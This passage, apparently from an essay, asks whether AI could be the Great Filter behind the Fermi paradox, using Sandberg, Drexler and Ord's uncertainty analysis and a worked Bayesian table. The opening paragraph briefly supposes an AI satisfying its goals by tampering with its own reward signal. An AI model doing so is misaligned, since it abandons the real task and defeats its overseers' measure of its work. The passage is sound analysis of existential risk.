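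Another reply is that the AI might not want resources beyond its own solar system. For example, it might satisfy its goals by tampering with its own reward signal. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses a similar proposal by Popov, that a rational AI would have no reason to expand because it lacks the human desire for prestige. The paper answers that what is rational depends on an agent's goals. An AI that wanted to preserve knowledge or reduce its risk of destruction could have good reason to send out probes, perhaps small and quiet ones. The sky could then look empty even if machines were present, and the silence would be weak evidence about whether civilisations die.

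*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026), which attributes the silence to falling populations, says that machines will never become conscious and will remain tools, so they won't colonise the galaxy after their makers are gone. But the probes Bostrom describes are tools, and it is unclear why they would need consciousness to mine, build and launch.

Each of these replies describes something that could happen to some civilisations, but one of them, or some combination, would have to apply to virtually all civilisations to explain an empty galaxy.

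### Is there a paradox to explain?

All of this assumes that many civilisations reached our stage. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this assumption is unjustified. People usually put a single best guess into each term of the Drake equation, as Garrett does, and multiplying these guesses hides how uncertain they are. Critics found the same fault in Cotra's model of AI timelines.

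"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation arising at each star. Each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion per star. With 100 billion stars, that predicts 100 civilisations, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10^44. But if the nine factors are drawn at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilisations because a few draws produce very crowded galaxies, while many others combine several low factors and produce empty ones.

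Nobody knows how often chemistry produces life, and Sandberg and colleagues think the plausible rates span at least 200 orders of magnitude. When they gave every term in the Drake equation a range, the average number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. They put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 52%, and alone in the observable universe at 38%. These numbers depend on their own judgement of how little biologists know. When they instead recombined other researchers' published estimates, they still got about a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

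Sandberg and colleagues then asked how much the silence should change these figures. The lack of signals from nearby stars raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy only slightly, from 52% to between 53% and 57%. The absence of any settlement raises it to 99.6%, if the assumptions about how easily civilisations could spread are right. Almost all of the change is in the estimate of how often life begins, because that estimate is the most uncertain. The median estimate of how long civilisations last falls by at most about half. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether humanity will soon die out.

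A simplified calculation shows what this means for AI. Let c be the chance, before looking at the sky, that 100 million civilisations have reached our stage, and suppose that otherwise we are the only one. Let f be the chance that AI is so deadly that it stops virtually every civilisation and leaves no visible machines. If nothing else could keep the galaxy empty, then after seeing the empty sky

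chance that AI is that deadly = f / (1 − c + c × f)

With f at 1%, the answer depends on how sure someone was that civilisations are common.

| Chance that civilisations are common (c) | Chance that AI is a near-universal filter, after seeing an empty sky |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |

The silence makes AI a likely filter only for someone who was already almost certain that civilisations are common. Allowing for other possible filters would lower all three results. The difficulty of forecasting affects the results only through f. If civilisations often fail to see AI coming, f should be somewhat higher but still small, because failing often is far short of failing almost always.

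New evidence about biology could change the answer more than new evidence about forecasting. Sandberg and colleagues find that their conclusion about humanity's future would no longer hold if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the earlier steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude. Finding life on Mars that originated separately from life on Earth would narrow that uncertainty considerably.
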